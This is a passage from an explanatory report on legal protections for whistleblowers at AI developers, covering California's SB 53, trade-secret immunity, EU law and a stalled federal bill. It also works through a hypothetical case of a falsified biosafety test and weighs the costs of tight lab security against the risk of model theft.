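An employee who sues need only show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can block a dismissal while the case continues. LawAI notes that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a small sum for a large developer, but the employee can also win damages and legal fees.

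SB 53 doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators. If METR's staff at Anthropic reported the company to the state and Anthropic ended their access in response, they would have no claim under this law.

Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes a November suit in which the attorney general, who receives the reports, accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims. It's unclear whether any employee's report contributed to the suit. The attorney general must publish an anonymized summary of the reports every year from January 2027, which should give outsiders a first idea of how much staff use the law.

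### Trade-secret immunity and European law

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers, including contractors, immunity from liability under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. The only purpose of the disclosure must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and the immunity does not cover breaking into a system to get the secret.

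It also doesn't always end a lawsuit quickly. In 2016 a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss a suit by the insurer Unum against an employee who had given company documents to his lawyer, because the court couldn't yet tell whether he had taken them only to report wrongdoing.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and colleagues who help them. Since August 2, 2026, it has covered reports about violations of the AI Act, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The EU's AI Office began enforcing the act that day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). People who work with a developer of general-purpose models can report the developer to the office anonymously, in any official EU language, and include documents, according to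 Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*. The office should tell them within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it has done.

Unlike California's law, the directive also protects people who go public if officials fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. An engineer in San Francisco could probably use the AI Office's tool, but European law probably wouldn't stop an American employer from dismissing them for using it.

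### The stalled federal bill

No US federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Grassley and five other senators introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would also cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system. It would therefore probably have protected Aschenbrenner for his memo to the board, but not for the document he sent to outside researchers.

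In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill of that name but want changes. Under the current wording, a company could claim that it had responded properly to a danger, and the whistleblower would have to prove otherwise. The bill also doesn't cover violations of state laws such as SB 53 or protect people who test a model for an outside organization. Its list of forbidden reprisals doesn't include threats to an employee's visa.

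In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The US House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), from the same month, also had a section on whistleblowers. But by mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the November elections. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Nothing public suggests that Congress had passed the whistleblower protections by early December.

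Congress could also weaken the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would override state AI laws, though it's unclear whether that would include these protections.

### A researcher who finds a falsified safety test

Rivas, a hypothetical researcher at a large California developer, tests whether models help people make biological weapons. The company publicly reports that its new model gave dangerous help on 12 of 100 questions. Rivas finds the original results, where the number was 60, and a message from her manager telling a colleague to drop the worst answers before publication.

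If the message means what it seems to, the company has broken SB 53's ban on materially false statements. The law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, so the message matters as much as the numbers. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the manager removing questions that turned out to be faulty. Rivas needs reasonable cause for her belief, even if it turns out to be wrong.

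| Whom Rivas tells | Protection |
|---|---|
| The state attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| Her manager's superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Yes |
| The company's anonymous channel | Yes, if she has reasonable cause for her belief |
| Her own lawyer, in confidence | Immunity under trade-secret law |
| A colleague with no authority to act | Probably none |
| A journalist or an outside safety group | Generally none under SB 53 |

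Rivas can show the attorney general the original results, the message and the public report, even if the results contain trade secrets. It is less clear whether she can copy them. Courts often consider how an employee got the documents and whether they took more than they needed to report the problem. Her safest course is to write down the file names, dates and locations, and ask a lawyer before copying anything. The attorney general can then demand the originals from the company.

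The law doesn't protect everything Rivas might do to expose the manager. She could lose her job or face a lawsuit if she used a colleague's password to read the manager's email, secretly recorded a private meeting or downloaded the whole team's files. Copying the model's weights would be especially hard to justify, since she could prove her point with the test results alone. If she posted the 60 dangerous answers online, she would also give them to the people the test was meant to stop.

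### Safeguards for dissent

SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made a report. According to the code published by FindLaw, officers and directors must see the reports every quarter, except any who are accused in them. The company can run the channel itself, but an outside law firm that answers to independent board members would be a better choice, because a frightened researcher may not believe that a company's own form is anonymous.

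Investigators should not report to anyone whose conduct they are examining. In Rivas's case, this rules out her manager's department. It also rules out the insider-risk team, which could easily start by asking why she opened the files. If someone accuses the chief executive, the independent board members should hire the investigator.

The company should not monitor protected reports or try to find out who made them. OpenAI has reportedly used ChatGPT to trace leaks, and the same method could just as easily identify someone who had written to a regulator. Staff should be able to reach the reporting channel from their own phones, outside the company's network. If the security team comes across a report while investigating a theft, it should stop reading and pass the material to an outside lawyer, who returns only the parts about the theft. American prosecutors similarly use separate teams to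 keep suspects' messages to their lawyers out of a case.

A thief could claim to be a whistleblower, so the limits on copying weights should apply to everyone, including people who have made a report.

Someone independent should also review dismissals before they take effect. If the company sent only whistleblowers' dismissals for review, managers would learn who had reported them, so the reviewer has to see every dismissal. A company with 5,000 employees that dismisses 2% of them each year would have about 100 cases a year to review. The reviewer should ask whether the company has punished others the same way for the same act. In Aschenbrenner's case, that would have meant checking what happened to others who had shared planning documents with outside researchers.

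Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation if a company punishes an employee within 90 days of the employee making a protected report. Employees who expected to lose their jobs could then file a report to protect themselves. But the company could rebut the presumption with records of problems from before the report, which a well-run company would have.

### What tight security costs

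Secrecy makes it harder to hire researchers, who often want to publish. In a 2004 study, the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that employers who let scientists publish paid about 25% less. Frontier developers can afford to pay more, but money may not make up for the lack of a public record of one's work. Apple began letting its AI researchers publish in late 2016, after Bloomberg reported that the company's secrecy was hurting recruitment. After Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules, a researcher told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that being unable to publish could end a scientific career.

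Secrecy can also slow the work of people who stay. In his talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described young soldiers who ran calculating machines for the atomic bomb without knowing what the numbers were for. They took nine months to solve three problems. After J. Robert Oppenheimer let Feynman tell them, they solved nine in three months. Feynman credited both their greater motivation and a new way of running several problems at once. OpenAI staff told the *Financial Times* that the policy of restricting projects to people admitted to them had made some people's work difficult, though the company later relaxed it somewhat.

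An overreaction to a suspected loss can be even more expensive. In July 2004 Los Alamos stopped almost all its work after two classified disks seemed to be missing and a student suffered a laser injury. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed and that staff had only made labels for them. Official estimates of the shutdown's cost ranged from about $120 million to $370 million, including money spent fixing safety problems.

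Harsh investigations can discourage criticism as well. Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, two former members of Congress, examined Los Alamos in 2000, after the Wen Ho Lee case and the temporary disappearance of two hard drives. They reported that these events and a wildfire had devastated morale and productivity. Employees who have watched the FBI question their colleagues may be slower to admit a mistake or challenge a manager.

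Some critics resign. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning that AI could threaten human survival. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, then published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Lau and colleagues don't say that the resignation prompted the essay. The resignation does show that an employee can cause a public argument without revealing secrets, though the company still loses a critic who might have spotted its next mistake.

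Secrecy also reduces the number of people who could notice an error. Feynman recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant didn't know what made their material dangerous, because the army had kept the purpose of the work from them. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, realized they were handling it in ways that could start a nuclear chain reaction. The plant became safer only after the army let Feynman explain the physics to the engineers there.

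Suppose each person who reads a safety test has a 5% chance of noticing a serious flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one notices is 99% with 100 readers and 40% with 10. If each reader also has a 0.1% chance of becoming compromised in a year, cutting the group from 100 to 10 lowers the chance of at least one compromise from about 10% to 1%. That reduction doesn't justify missing more flaws when the material is test results, which are of limited use to a thief, but it could justify restricting access to a valuable training method.

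### Whether a theft would cost more

Supporters of strict security reply that a serious theft would do more harm than all these delays and lost candidates. Whether they are right depends on how likely a theft is and how much the controls reduce that risk. Suppose the controls slow research by 10%, or about five weeks a year, and a theft would erase a six-month lead. In terms of time alone, the controls are worthwhile if they lower the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 20 percentage points. A reduction that large seems unlikely if the only threat is an occasional dishonest employee, but plausible if a capable state is trying hard to get in.

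This calculation leaves out everyone outside the company. If a thief used a stolen model for cyberattacks, the victims would have gained nothing from the developer's faster research. The public could also suffer if secrecy hid a flaw in the developer's model.

The choice is easier for some controls than for others. A cap on outgoing data makes weights harder to steal, and everyone can still read a safety test and object to it. Restricting the test results to a few people close to the manager would do almost nothing to protect the weights, and it might have kept Rivas from finding the missing answers.
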